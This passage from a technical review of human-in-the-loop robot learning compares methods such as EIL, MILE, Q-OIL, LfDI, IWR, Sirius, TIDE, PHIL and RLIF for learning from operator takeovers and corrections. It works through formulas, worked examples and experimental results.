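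EIL learns a function Q(s, a) that scores action a in situation s. Unlike the critics in ThriftyDAgger, this score is a cost, so higher is worse, and it doesn't estimate future reward. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. With B as the boundary between good enough and bad, the recording gives three kinds of constraint:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the policy's actions well before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) > B for its actions in the pre-intervention window;
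- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the operator's action a and every alternative a′.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. The penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for an acceptable action, max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for a bad one, and the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the alternatives a′ for an action the operator took. With B = 0, a push in the pre-intervention window with a cost of −0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.4, which training reduces by raising the cost. An acceptable action with the same cost incurs no penalty, and training is not meant to improve on it. Engineers can also mark the situations where the operator starts driving as bad, since the robot is already in trouble when she takes over.

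*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, gives an example of what can go wrong if the learner is trained only on the expert's actions. Turning left at the first junction leads to trouble, and turning right does not. Whenever the learner turns left, the expert takes over at the next junction and demonstrates the best way out. A policy that always turns left and then copies the way out perfectly has zero error on the intervention data, yet it needs rescuing on every run. EIL penalises the left turn. The example proves that this failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is, because it leaves out the ordinary demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts with, which might have shown the right turn.

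The test of EIL used a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, and its cost function combined a few measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The window was 15 steps, or about 3 metres of driving. Behaviour cloning had not learned to avoid collisions after 24 demonstrations. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them with 223 steps of human driving out of 560, and EIL with 311 out of 1,120.

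So HG-DAgger was quicker here, but its final policy weaved. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also learned from the smooth stretches where the human didn't intervene. EIL also did better than HG-DAgger with the same amount of data in simulation, where the expert was a program.

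The experiments also varied how readily the simulated expert stepped in. An intermediate setting worked best. A very eager expert kept the learner from making mistakes it could have learned from, and a very patient one gave it almost no feedback.

Like DAgger, EIL has a guarantee that requires convexity, but EIL's covers these penalties instead of copying errors. It holds even if the operator only presses a stop button and never demonstrates a recovery. But the guarantee is relative to the labels, so bad labels limit the result. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used an expert network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

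### Modelling the decision to intervene

EIL treats the operator's judgement as a fixed boundary. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık treat it as a decision in which the operator weighs what she expects the robot to do against the effort of taking over. She will probably step in if the arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar, but may not bother if the jar is plastic.

Let a be the action she would take herself and a′ the action she expects from the robot. She has to decide before the robot acts, so her expectation matters and the robot's actual action does not. In MILE, the probability that she intervenes is

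Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here Q is the value of an action (higher is now better), E is the average over what she expects, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Statisticians call a model that uses Φ this way a *probit model*.

Nobody knows the operator's Q, so Korkmaz and Bıyık replace it. They assume that she chooses actions with a probability proportional to e^Q, in which case the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Averaging over the actions she might take gives

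P(intervene) = E[Φ(ln π_h(a) − E[ln π_h(a′)] − c)],

where π_h(a) is the probability that she would choose a in the current situation.

Suppose that when a connector jams, she would back off 90% of the time and push 10% of the time, and that she is sure the robot will push. The chance that she intervenes is about 81% with c = 1, but 19% if taking over is laborious and c = 3. If she expects the robot to back off, the chance is 14% even with c = 1. The learner can therefore infer less from a stretch without a takeover when the controls are awkward to use.

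MILE trains two networks together, a policy that stands in for π_h and a *mental model* that predicts what the operator expects of the robot. The training loss gives equal weight to the error in predicting when she took over and the error in predicting what she then did. Time steps without a takeover contribute to the first error, so they also shape the policy. After training, only the policy runs on the robot.

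In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat every alternative, including HG-DAgger, after 15 supervised runs. However, the simulated operator used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage. A more informative test used a real arm and a real person. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a tightly fitting hole, starting from a policy that could not do it. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the competing imitation methods barely improved.

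Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task. The participants were in control for around 30% to 40% of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would be right 60% to 70% of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than that, and better than a neural network trained on the participants' earlier rounds. MILE assumes that operators have accurate expectations of the policy, and each participant had first watched three runs of the initial policy, which helped them form such expectations. MILE also uses only the current situation, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it doesn't fit an operator who waits a few seconds to see whether the robot recovers.

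### What people do when they supervise

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the question so far, found that people do wait in this way. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated arm once on each of three tasks while it learned by trial and error. This gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, around 40,000 of them under human control. The participants watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse.

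To judge the takeovers, the team trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with estimates of two values. V*(s) is the value of situation s, which is lower when success is further away in time, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the policy's actions should have looked worse at takeovers than elsewhere. They did not. Compared with the best available action, the policy's action was about equally good in both cases. What differed was recent progress, measured as

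V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}),

the change in value over the last k steps. Takeovers typically followed a period in which the value had stopped rising or had begun to fall, and this was true for every participant. The team describes the participants as intervening when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If those were also their instructions, the result partly reflects what they had been asked to do.

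*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) supports the finding for a robot exploring an area. Novices stepped in when the robot visibly stopped, while experienced operators gave it more time and reacted to inefficient routes. One participant of intermediate skill waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. At ten steps a second, the robot would be stuck for 100 to 200 steps, and a 15-step window would label most of them acceptable.

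The corrections themselves were also poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by

steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action.

The reference policy scores 1 by definition. The participants' corrections averaged 3.16 and human demonstrations 1.91. If the best action would leave the arm 10 steps from the goal, a typical correction would leave it about 32 steps away and a typical demonstration about 19. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended further from the goal than it started. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the policy's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

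The gap between corrections and demonstrations may come partly from the situations in which they begin. Demonstrations begin from a tidy start, while a takeover begins with the arm in trouble and a person who has just picked up the controls. The scores also depend on a learned value function, which may be less reliable in unusual situations. In either case, a method that treats every correction as a perfect example still trains the policy on the poor actions.

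The participants' corrections also differed from what the policies eventually learned. In the same situations, the final policy's actions had equal or higher value, although the humans and the final policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The team concludes that the humans and policies were often using different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. This evidence is indirect, because a human following the same strategy less precisely would also choose lower-value actions. Where the strategies do differ, copying both can keep the policy from settling on one grasp. The Q-OIL method therefore uses corrections to guide the robot's own exploration and imitates them only lightly.

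### A simulated operator that watches progress

Because tests with people are slow, many teams develop their methods with simulated operators. These often step in as soon as the policy chooses a poor action, which is not what the eight participants did. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated operator from their data. It intervenes with

- probability p₁ if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ;
- probability p₂ otherwise.

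Suppose k = 10 and δ = 0.02. If the value rises from 0.40 to 0.41 over ten steps, progress is 0.01, which is below δ, and the simulated operator intervenes with probability p₁. If the value rises to 0.50 instead, progress is above δ and the probability is p₂. The team chose the k and δ that best predicted human takeovers, using the same values for all tasks and participants. They set p₁ and p₂ from how often people intervened. Once the simulated operator takes over, it stays in control for a duration drawn from the human recordings. Its actions come from a half-trained policy that succeeds 50% to 70% of the time, so its corrections are imperfect too.

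On human data not used for fitting, the progress model found 61% of the time steps in which a person intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But when the progress model predicted an intervention, it was right only 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the other model and 8.4% for random guessing, so it captures a general tendency but predicts poorly whether a person will intervene at a particular moment.

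A simulated operator can still be useful if it leads researchers to choose the right method. To test this, the team had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. They ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the experiment with each simulated operator. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.0, but the other simulated operators did not. HG-DAgger looked better than it should with an operator that reacts to single bad actions, and so did a method called HIL with one that intervenes at random.

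With six methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking would lower the correlation to 0.94. Two of the six were versions of Q-OIL. Two others, HIL and RLIF, learned almost nothing in the time allowed, so their order may have been due to chance. The perfect score is encouraging, but it comes from four people and two tasks. The model also requires V*, so researchers can use it only for tasks they have already solved some other way.

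### Late takeovers

If the operator in the connector example takes over at 22 seconds instead of 20, the 1.5-second window begins at 20.5, and the first 2.5 seconds of pushing count as acceptable. By the time she takes over, the connector is wedged more tightly, so her correction shows how to free a badly jammed connector but not how to react at the moment of the tilt. The policy may learn to free the connector and still jam the next one, and she will have to keep intervening until she takes over early enough.

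Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much this delay reduces performance, using a simulated humanoid and a program as the expert. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of expert data that differed in how late the expert stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

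Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the operator tolerates some accumulated error, rather than labeling single steps in the window as bad. Every step has a hidden cost, and she intervenes when the total over the last w steps exceeds her threshold κ, which is high when she is distracted.

Take a segment i that ended in a takeover at threshold κ_i, and a segment j that she let pass at threshold κ_j. If κ_i is at least as high as κ_j, then

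cost of i > κ_i ≥ κ_j ≥ cost of j,

so segment i must be the worse one. If κ_i is lower than κ_j, no conclusion follows, because an attentive operator may have stopped a small error in i while an inattentive one let a larger error pass in j.

LfDI trains a network c(s, a) to assign costs to single steps so that the totals agree with these comparisons. The predicted probability that i is worse than j is

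e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j)),

where C_i and C_j are the totals of the learned costs. With totals of 3 and 1, it is 88%. Carrying a connector normally occurs in segments with and without takeovers, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Pushing a tilted connector occurs mostly in segments that end in a takeover, so its cost rises, even if it happened several seconds earlier.

The comparisons alone do not constrain the costs enough, so LfDI also adds random errors to expert actions and trains the network to output the size of each error as its cost. The final policy learns to imitate the expert where there are expert actions and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

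Human experts supervised the method in three simulated driving tasks. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task and measure | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance travelled | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway: runs that ended early | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout: completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: runs that ended early | 36% | 30% | 24% |
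| Intersection: completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection: runs that ended early | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The advantage is large on the highway, where the team collected more than 2,200 interventions, and small at the intersection. EIL did badly on the highway because it treated all driving outside the window as good, including mistakes that the expert had noticed late. The team also asked people directly which of two segments was worse. With about as many answers as LfDI had interventions, this method covered 513 units on the highway and ended early in 83% of runs, no better than HG-DAgger.

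LfDI depends on knowing κ, and it gets κ by asking. After each intervention, the experts rated the situation on a four-point scale:

1. a minor mistake, such as a slight deviation;
2. a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, or a clear missed opportunity;
3. a critical state that would end the run without immediate action;
4. a crash, or a takeover too late to prevent one.

The experts also had a target level that rose as the policy improved, to imitate an operator who becomes less attentive. When Zhu and colleagues used this target in place of the experts' own ratings, the distance on the highway fell from 928 to 706 and the share of runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. LfDI still beat the other methods, but the ratings clearly matter. They are also hard to check, since an operator who was looking away when the trouble began may not know how late she intervened.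 Stretches without a takeover also need a threshold, but they contain no action that the operator could be asked about.

### Attention and trust

Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because the operator trusts it more to recover by itself. The evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people corrected a competent robot 6% to 8% earlier than a less competent one, when it had deviated about 35% less from the task. This may be because a mistake stands out more when everything else goes well. However, an operator who is willing to correct a good robot promptly might still stop watching it after an hour without mistakes.

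People's attention depends partly on what the robot is doing. *Attune* (2026) studied where people looked on a screen showing six robot video feeds. They concentrated when they could tell what a robot was trying to do, and their gaze became passive when they couldn't. One participant was bored while a robot was stuck but paid attention again as soon as it seemed to find a new object. This is a problem for anyone who relies on takeovers, because a stuck robot often needs help.

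Tiredness is hard to demonstrate. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) predicted that drivers would react more slowly in their second drive, but they reacted faster, both in a simulator and on a real train. Practice is the most likely explanation, and it may have hidden the effect of fatigue. In the simulator, the drivers also rarely missed the dead man's handle, a control they must operate to show that they are alert. Their response had probably become automatic, so it revealed little about their attention.

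*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which introduced Sirius, names the mental burden of monitoring as a problem for future work, and it is still uncertain how much operators slow down in taking over during a long shift with a mostly reliable robot. A team could measure this on its own robot by having the arm occasionally make a harmless, planned mistake and timing the operator's reaction. This would estimate her delay without relying on her memory. The mistakes would have to vary, or she might learn to respond to them as automatically as the train drivers did to the handle.

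## Updating the policy by imitation

At the end of a shift, engineers have recordings in which every time step has one of the four labels. The most direct way to improve the policy is to run behaviour cloning again on some or all of these steps. The engineers have to decide whether to retrain from scratch, whose actions to copy, how much weight to give each step, and how often to update.

### Retraining or fine-tuning

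*Retraining* goes back to a fixed starting point and trains on all the data collected so far, while *fine-tuning* continues from the latest policy. Retraining a VLA from its pretrained weights keeps the benefit of pretraining. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) starts every round from the same pretrained VLA or, for its smaller diffusion policies, from the same initial weights. Diffusion policies produce an action chunk by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

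A retrained policy doesn't depend on the order in which the corrections arrived. If engineers find that one operator's corrections were poor, they can delete them and train again, whereas a fine-tuned policy has already learned from them. But retraining is slow. Ai and colleagues need about seven hours on eight H100 processors for one round of training the VLA, so four rounds take more than a day. They suggest incremental updates to reduce this time but did not test them.

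The data also keeps growing. Sirius trains each new policy from scratch while the current one stays in use. *Robot Learning on the Job* tested five rules for discarding runs once 500 are stored. The rules removed the runs with the fewest interventions, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or a random selection. In two simulated tasks, only removing the runs with the fewest interventions did as well as keeping everything. This rule kept about 15% of the runs in one task and 30% in the other, and the policy reached 90% success in half as many training epochs.

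Fine-tuning is the practical choice when updates have to arrive within minutes, but it can erode skills the policy already had.

### Copying the policy as well as the operator

HG-DAgger discards the data recorded while the policy acted by itself. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that this can change the policy's behaviour too much. The new policy might approach the socket from another direction and get stuck in a place where nobody has corrected it. If training also copies the old policy's own actions, the new policy is more likely to reach situations for which it has corrections.

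They also noticed that operators tend to step in near a *bottleneck*, a part of the task where only a precise sequence of actions succeeds, and to hand back control once the robot is past it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), gives these steps extra weight. Let D_I be the set of intervention steps and D_R the set of all other steps. Each intervention step counts α times as much as any other, where

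α = |D_R| / |D_I|,

the ratio of the sizes of the two sets. With 1,000 intervention steps and 9,000 others, α is 9, and each set contributes half of the training. In practice, the computer draws equal numbers of steps from both sets and minimises the average of

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where π(s) is the policy's action in situation s and a is the recorded action.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm that operators watched in a web browser and steered with a smartphone. One operator supervised the arm threading a rod through a ring, and three supervised it loading a coffee machine. Each began with 30 demonstrations and went through three rounds of correction. The coffee policy's success rate rose from 52.0% to 87.5% with IWR, to 69.6% with HG-DAgger, and to 64.9% with an equivalent amount of additional demonstrations.

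IWR's better policies might also have led to better recordings, so the team retrained every method on each method's final data. The table gives the success rates for threading.

| Training method | On HG-DAgger's data | On data from copying everything equally | On IWR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| Copy everything equally | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

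IWR did best in every column, so its advantage doesn't come only from better data. On the coffee machine task, it beat HG-DAgger by 16 percentage points on either method's data. How much the weights help is less certain, because copying everything equally came within 1.3 points of IWR on IWR's own threading data. These policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images, and the success rates come from the best checkpoint (saved version) of each training run.

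### Four weights instead of two

IWR treats a good demonstration and a bad push just before a takeover alike, since neither is an intervention. Sirius, which first appeared in 2022 and then in a journal in 2025, gives each of the four labels its own weight. For a step with label c, the weight is

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the data with that label and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. Training then minimises the average of

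−w(c) ln π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action.

*Robot Learning on the Job* sets the share of interventions in training to 50% and the share of pre-intervention steps to zero. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the dataset, and autonomous execution gets the rest. The example below uses an invented dataset.

| Label | Share of the data | Share in Sirius training | Sirius weight | IWR weight |
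|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Autonomous execution | 65% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Pre-intervention window | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

The pre-intervention window covers 15 robot actions, because the operator took about two seconds to react.

The Sirius policies beat IWR's on two simulated and two real tasks, which included inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each method gathered its own recordings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. In a more direct test in simulation, the team varied the weights but kept the same first-round recordings. Success was highest when interventions made up half of the training, and it fell when the team removed the special treatment of any one label. The evidence from the real arm is more limited, with one operator per task, one training run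 per method and 32 trials of the most promising checkpoint.

A weight of zero keeps the policy from copying the pushes in the window. It doesn't teach the policy that pushing was wrong, so the policy may still push if it learns to from other data.

### When copying only the operator works better

Ai and colleagues compared four strategies: HG-DAgger, imitating all the data equally, weighting the data as Sirius does, and training a residual policy. They used two simulated tasks. A diffusion policy learned to put two strawberries in a bowl, and a VLA learned to open a fridge and then pick up a radio. Each strategy received four rounds of 25 correction runs.

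| Strategy | Strawberries, after 25 runs | Strawberries, after 100 runs | Fridge and radio, after 25 runs | Fridge and radio, after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.6% | 92.8% | 51.6% | 90.0% |
| Copy everything equally | 0.4% | 10.8% | 70.8% | 88.0% |
| Sirius's weights | 70.8% | 78.8% | 54.8% | 71.6% |
| Residual policy | 49.2% | 46.8% | 16.0% | 19.6% |

Before any corrections, the strawberry policy succeeded in 53.2% of tests and the fridge policy in 39.6%. Copying everything therefore made the strawberry policy much worse and the fridge policy much better. Ai and colleagues suspect that the strawberry policy had learned to copy its own mistakes in the recordings. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since five separately trained strawberry policies all scored below 15% with this strategy.

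The gap between HG-DAgger and Sirius is less certain. Sirius's strawberry policy fell to 37.6% after the third round and recovered to 78.8% after the fourth, which suggests that results can vary a lot between training runs. Each condition had only one training run, and the five random seeds behind each average changed only the test situations. Each strategy also collected corrections with its own policy, so the strategies had equal numbers of runs but different data.

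HG-DAgger lost to IWR in the earlier study but did well here, possibly for several reasons. Ai and colleagues began with 75 and 100 demonstrations instead of 30, which may have been enough to keep the new policy close to familiar situations. Their simulated corrections were also unusually clean, because a person decided when to take over but a motion planner with access to the simulation's state carried out the correction. By contrast, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human corrections often left the arm further from the goal than before. IWR was not among the four strategies Ai and colleagues compared, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

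HG-DAgger also worked with human corrections. In six real tasks, operators took over by touching the grip of a motorised leader arm, which on the mobile robot let them control its arms, torso and wheels together. After four rounds, the robots succeeded in at least 23 of 25 tests on every task. Averaged over the real and simulated tasks, success rose from 25.6% to 93.9% with 100 correction runs, compared with 58.3% with 100 extra demonstrations. Between the first and fourth rounds, the time operators spent in control per run fell by 72%, although they still had to watch each run in full. The real tests didn't compare HG-DAgger with other correction strategies, so they support using it but don't show that it is the best choice.

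The residual policy's poor result fits Xu and colleagues' recommendation to use residuals only when the base policy is nearly right. Ai and colleagues suggest that some of their corrections were too large for a residual to learn.

### Updating between rounds or during operation

Several small rounds should work better than one large batch, because later corrections can address the mistakes of the improved policy, but the measured gains are modest. Four rounds of HG-DAgger beat a single batch of the same size by 3.6 percentage points on the strawberries and 10.0 on the longer fridge task in simulations by Ai and colleagues. Mandlekar and colleagues, using IWR, found no significant difference for threading and a gain of about 7 points for the coffee machine, which has more bottlenecks.

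Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, update the policy while the robot is still at work. Their system, TIDE, follows this cycle:

1. The policy predicts chunks of 50 actions, and an operator with a VR controller takes over when necessary. For each action the robot executes, TIDE records whether it came from the policy or the person.
2. After each run, the operator confirms whether it succeeded. TIDE discards the unsuccessful runs.
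3. A separate computer fine-tunes the policy as the data arrives, with one training step for every five new control frames.
4. After every five successful runs, it releases a new version. The robot changes over only between runs, so no run mixes two versions.

The policy starts from demonstrations of the task. It has 3 billion parameters and predicts future video frames as well as actions.

#### Source labels

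TIDE copies both the operator and the policy but tells the network which is which. Each chunk A gets a label:

- ℓ(A) = 0 if all 50 actions came from the human;
- ℓ(A) = 1 if all 50 came from the policy;
- no label if the chunk mixes the two, in which case TIDE leaves it out of training.

The older demonstrations count as human. The network receives ℓ as an extra input, along with the camera images and the position of the arms. It learns through *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise into actions. Training mixes a recorded chunk A with noise ε,

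A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

with τ between 0 and 1. The network v then learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk, by minimising

‖v(A_τ, τ, s, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²,

where s is what the robot senses. A similar term trains the prediction of video frames.

The label marks whether an action came from a person or the policy, not whether it was good. The network learns how each acts in a given situation, and both kinds of data can improve its general grasp of the task. When the robot runs by itself, TIDE always sets ℓ = 0 so that the network produces the human kind of action. This may be why TIDE can do without Sirius's pre-intervention window, because a bad push before a takeover is labeled as the policy's action rather than a person's.

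#### How much a few human seconds count

TIDE draws one-sixth of its training data from older demonstrations and the rest from the current session. It balances human and policy chunks within the session's data, so human corrections and policy execution each make up about 42% of the training data.

The task of inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder shows what this means. The session contained 41 successful runs and 38,839 frames, or 21.6 minutes of motion. A human controlled 1,432 of the frames and the policy controlled 37,407. Balancing the two gives each human frame

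37,407 / 1,432 ≈ 26

times the weight of a policy frame. The true ratio for chunks is probably higher, because a takeover of 100 frames contains only 51 chunks that are entirely human, and one of fewer than 50 frames contains none.

At 30 frames a second, those 1,432 frames are only 48 seconds of human motion, yet they account for about two-fifths of the training. This lets rare corrections have an effect, but it also makes a clumsy correction count 26 times as much.

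Training also requires substantial computing. At one step per five frames, it takes about 7,800 steps of 0.4 seconds each, or about 52 minutes on eight H100 processors. This is more than twice as long as the robot is in motion, so training catches up during the pauses between runs. Gu and colleagues report that every session, including training, took less than an hour.

#### What the tests found

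Gu and colleagues tested the methods on a two-armed robot, using four tasks: inserting the bit, folding a towel, putting a towel on a hanger, and packing a chain into a box. They ran each method 20 times on each task without human takeover, from the same set of starting positions. They measured progress as the share of a task's milestones that the robot completed, and also counted the runs in which it completed all of them.

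TIDE made more progress than the initial policy on all four tasks, and more than a policy trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations. The most informative comparison was with a policy that stayed fixed during collection and was trained afterwards, with the same objective and number of training steps. TIDE made as much progress as this policy on two tasks and more on the other two. It completed the same number of bit insertions, one more run on each towel task and two more on the chain. Four additional successes in 80 runs are too few to establish a difference, and Gu and colleagues call the final performance comparable. The benefit of updating during operation is that the policy improves sooner, while the operator is still there.

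The source labels were also tested, but only on the bit-insertion task. Progress was 80.0% with TIDE, 65.0% without the labels, and 67.5% when the session's data included only the human chunks. The task has two milestones, so the robot could reach 40 in 20 runs, and it reached 32, 26 and 27 respectively. The result favours including both the labels and the policy's own chunks, but the differences are only five or six milestones.

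The intervention ratio also fell during the bit-insertion session. Gu and colleagues do not treat this as proof of learning, since other things can also change over a session.

They acknowledge that keeping only successful runs may bias the data, that they did not repeat whole sessions to measure variation, and that they did not test whether the policy retains its skills over the long term. Fast updates also leave little time for the validation that Gao and colleagues require before release. The operator is then the first to see how each new version behaves, and must be ready to stop it.

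### Learning from the motion the operator rejected

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's bad actions as examples of what to avoid, which none of the methods above does. Its method, PHIL, also lets the operator correct an error before it happens.

PHIL applies the idea behind Predictive Preference Learning, which Cai, Peng and Zhou proposed in 2025, to real robot arms. The earlier method shows the operator the policy's predicted path. When the operator takes over, the method applies the preference expressed by the takeover to predicted future situations as well. Cai, Peng and Zhou tested it in simulated driving and manipulation.

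The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path in the actual workspace. Every half second, the policy predicts the next 30 actions, which gives her a 1.5-second preview. If the path leads towards a mistake, she takes over before the robot gets there. The policy keeps predicting while she steers, and she hands back control when the planned path looks right again.

Each prediction the operator doesn't accept becomes a rejected chunk A⁻, which is paired with a preferred chunk A⁺, the 30 actions the robot executed from the same moment. In a takeover that begins with a new prediction and lasts three seconds, the policy makes six predictions. The last one counts as accepted, because she saw it and handed back control, so the takeover yields five pairs.

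Let ℓ(A) now stand for the policy's ordinary imitation loss on chunk A, which is low when the policy would readily produce A. PHIL calculates

Δ = ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)

and minimises the average of

L_pref = −ln σ(βΔ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The constant β sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the policy finds both chunks equally natural (Δ = 0), 0.13 if Δ = 2, and 2.13 if Δ = −2. The full training loss is

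L = L_base + λL_pref,

where L_base is the imitation loss on the original demonstrations and λ sets the weight of the preferences. The first term is important because Δ can grow even if the policy gets worse at both chunks, provided it gets worse at the rejected one faster. Continued training on the demonstrations works against this.

#### Results against HG-DAgger

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove, and putting a lemon in a drawer. For each task and each number of initial demonstrations, they collected five correction runs of each kind and ran 25 tests per method. Across all conditions, a diffusion policy succeeded in an average of 44.0% of tests with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL. A pretrained VLA averaged 57.8% with HG-DAgger and 76.9% with PHIL, excluding the banana task because the VLA could already do it.

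These comparisons change two things at once, because HG-DAgger learned from ordinary, *reactive* corrections and PHIL from *proactive* ones made with the preview. Another experiment with the diffusion policy separates the two, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each task. The averages below are calculated from its results on the four tasks. The mixed data had three reactive runs and two proactive ones.

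| Correction data | HG-DAgger | PHIL's preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 37% | 31% |
| Proactive | 40% | 54% |
| Mixed | 52% | 12% |

The policy averaged 16% before any corrections. The preview alone helped HG-DAgger little, and the preference loss alone slightly worsened results on reactive data. Together they gave the best average, though HG-DAgger on mixed data came within two points.

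PHIL's failure on mixed data is a serious weakness, because its policy ended up worse than before the corrections. One possible explanation is that the pairs contradict one another. The preferred chunk may back away from an object after a late takeover but move towards it after an early one. An operator with a headset will sometimes notice a problem late, so real recordings will probably mix some late takeovers with early ones. Anyone who uses PHIL should check when the takeovers began and leave out the late ones.

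#### Needless recovery motions

A policy that copies many late corrections can also learn to recover when nothing has gone wrong. It might approach a connector correctly, back off as the operator did after a jam, and approach again. Jiang and colleagues counted such motions in 120 successful runs of policies trained with HG-DAgger on each kind of correction. Policies trained on reactive corrections made 214 needless recoveries, compared with 21 for those trained on proactive corrections.

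Corrections made up a similar share of both training sets, so the difference probably comes from when the operators stepped in. PHIL's own policies showed the same pattern. But a robot trained without examples of recovery may be unable to recover from a real error, which could be why HG-DAgger did best with a mixture.

### Choosing a method

HG-DAgger with retraining is a sensible first choice for a team that has a good set of demonstrations and time to train overnight. It is simple and has worked on the widest range of real tasks among the methods covered here. With only a few dozen demonstrations, the segments where the policy acted on its own are more likely to be worth keeping, weighted as in IWR or Sirius. Imitating all segments with equal weight is the riskiest option because it can make the robot perform worse than it did before the update.

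Updating during operation makes sense when the robot and operator are available for a single session and there is enough computing power nearby. TIDE's source labels don't depend on such updates, since the fixed policy in the comparison also used them. An overnight training run could therefore include them. PHIL suits slow tasks in which the operator can use the preview to see a mistake coming.

These strategies differ mostly in how they use the recordings, so a team can reuse the same recordings for several of them. For example, it can train two policies on one day's data and compare them in an evaluation where the operator does not take over. This requires more computing and testing but no further corrections from the operator.

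## Updating the policy by reinforcement learning

A policy trained by imitation is limited by the actions it copies, which are often clumsy, as Teegavarapu and colleagues showed. Copying even a skilful correction can teach the policy the wrong behaviour. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies her learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

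*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on the results of its actions. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, for example 1 when the connector is fully inserted and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible, which doesn't require it to move the way the operator does. The policy can therefore learn a faster way to insert the connector than she showed it.

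Most of the methods below train a critic, the learned estimate of future reward that ThriftyDAgger also uses. Training moves the critic's output Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. This is *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. Because the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next situation, a reward at the end of the task gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it. With γ = 0.99, success is worth 0.61 from 50 steps away and 0.37 from 100 steps away, so the critic favours quick solutions. The policy then trains to choose actions with a high Q.

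The recordings contain the operator's actions and those of older policies. The learning method must therefore be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

### A penalty for each takeover

RLIF needs no task reward. The policy's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the policy does best by avoiding takeovers. The operator's corrections also enter the training data, but RLIF doesn't treat them as correct. The operator therefore has to recognise trouble, but doesn't need to be good at getting out of it.

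TD learning also partly compensates for her slow reactions. If she reacts two seconds late at ten steps a second, the mistake 20 steps before the penalised step still receives about −0.82 with γ = 0.99. The harmless steps in between are penalised too, but they also occur in runs without takeovers, which raises their average return.

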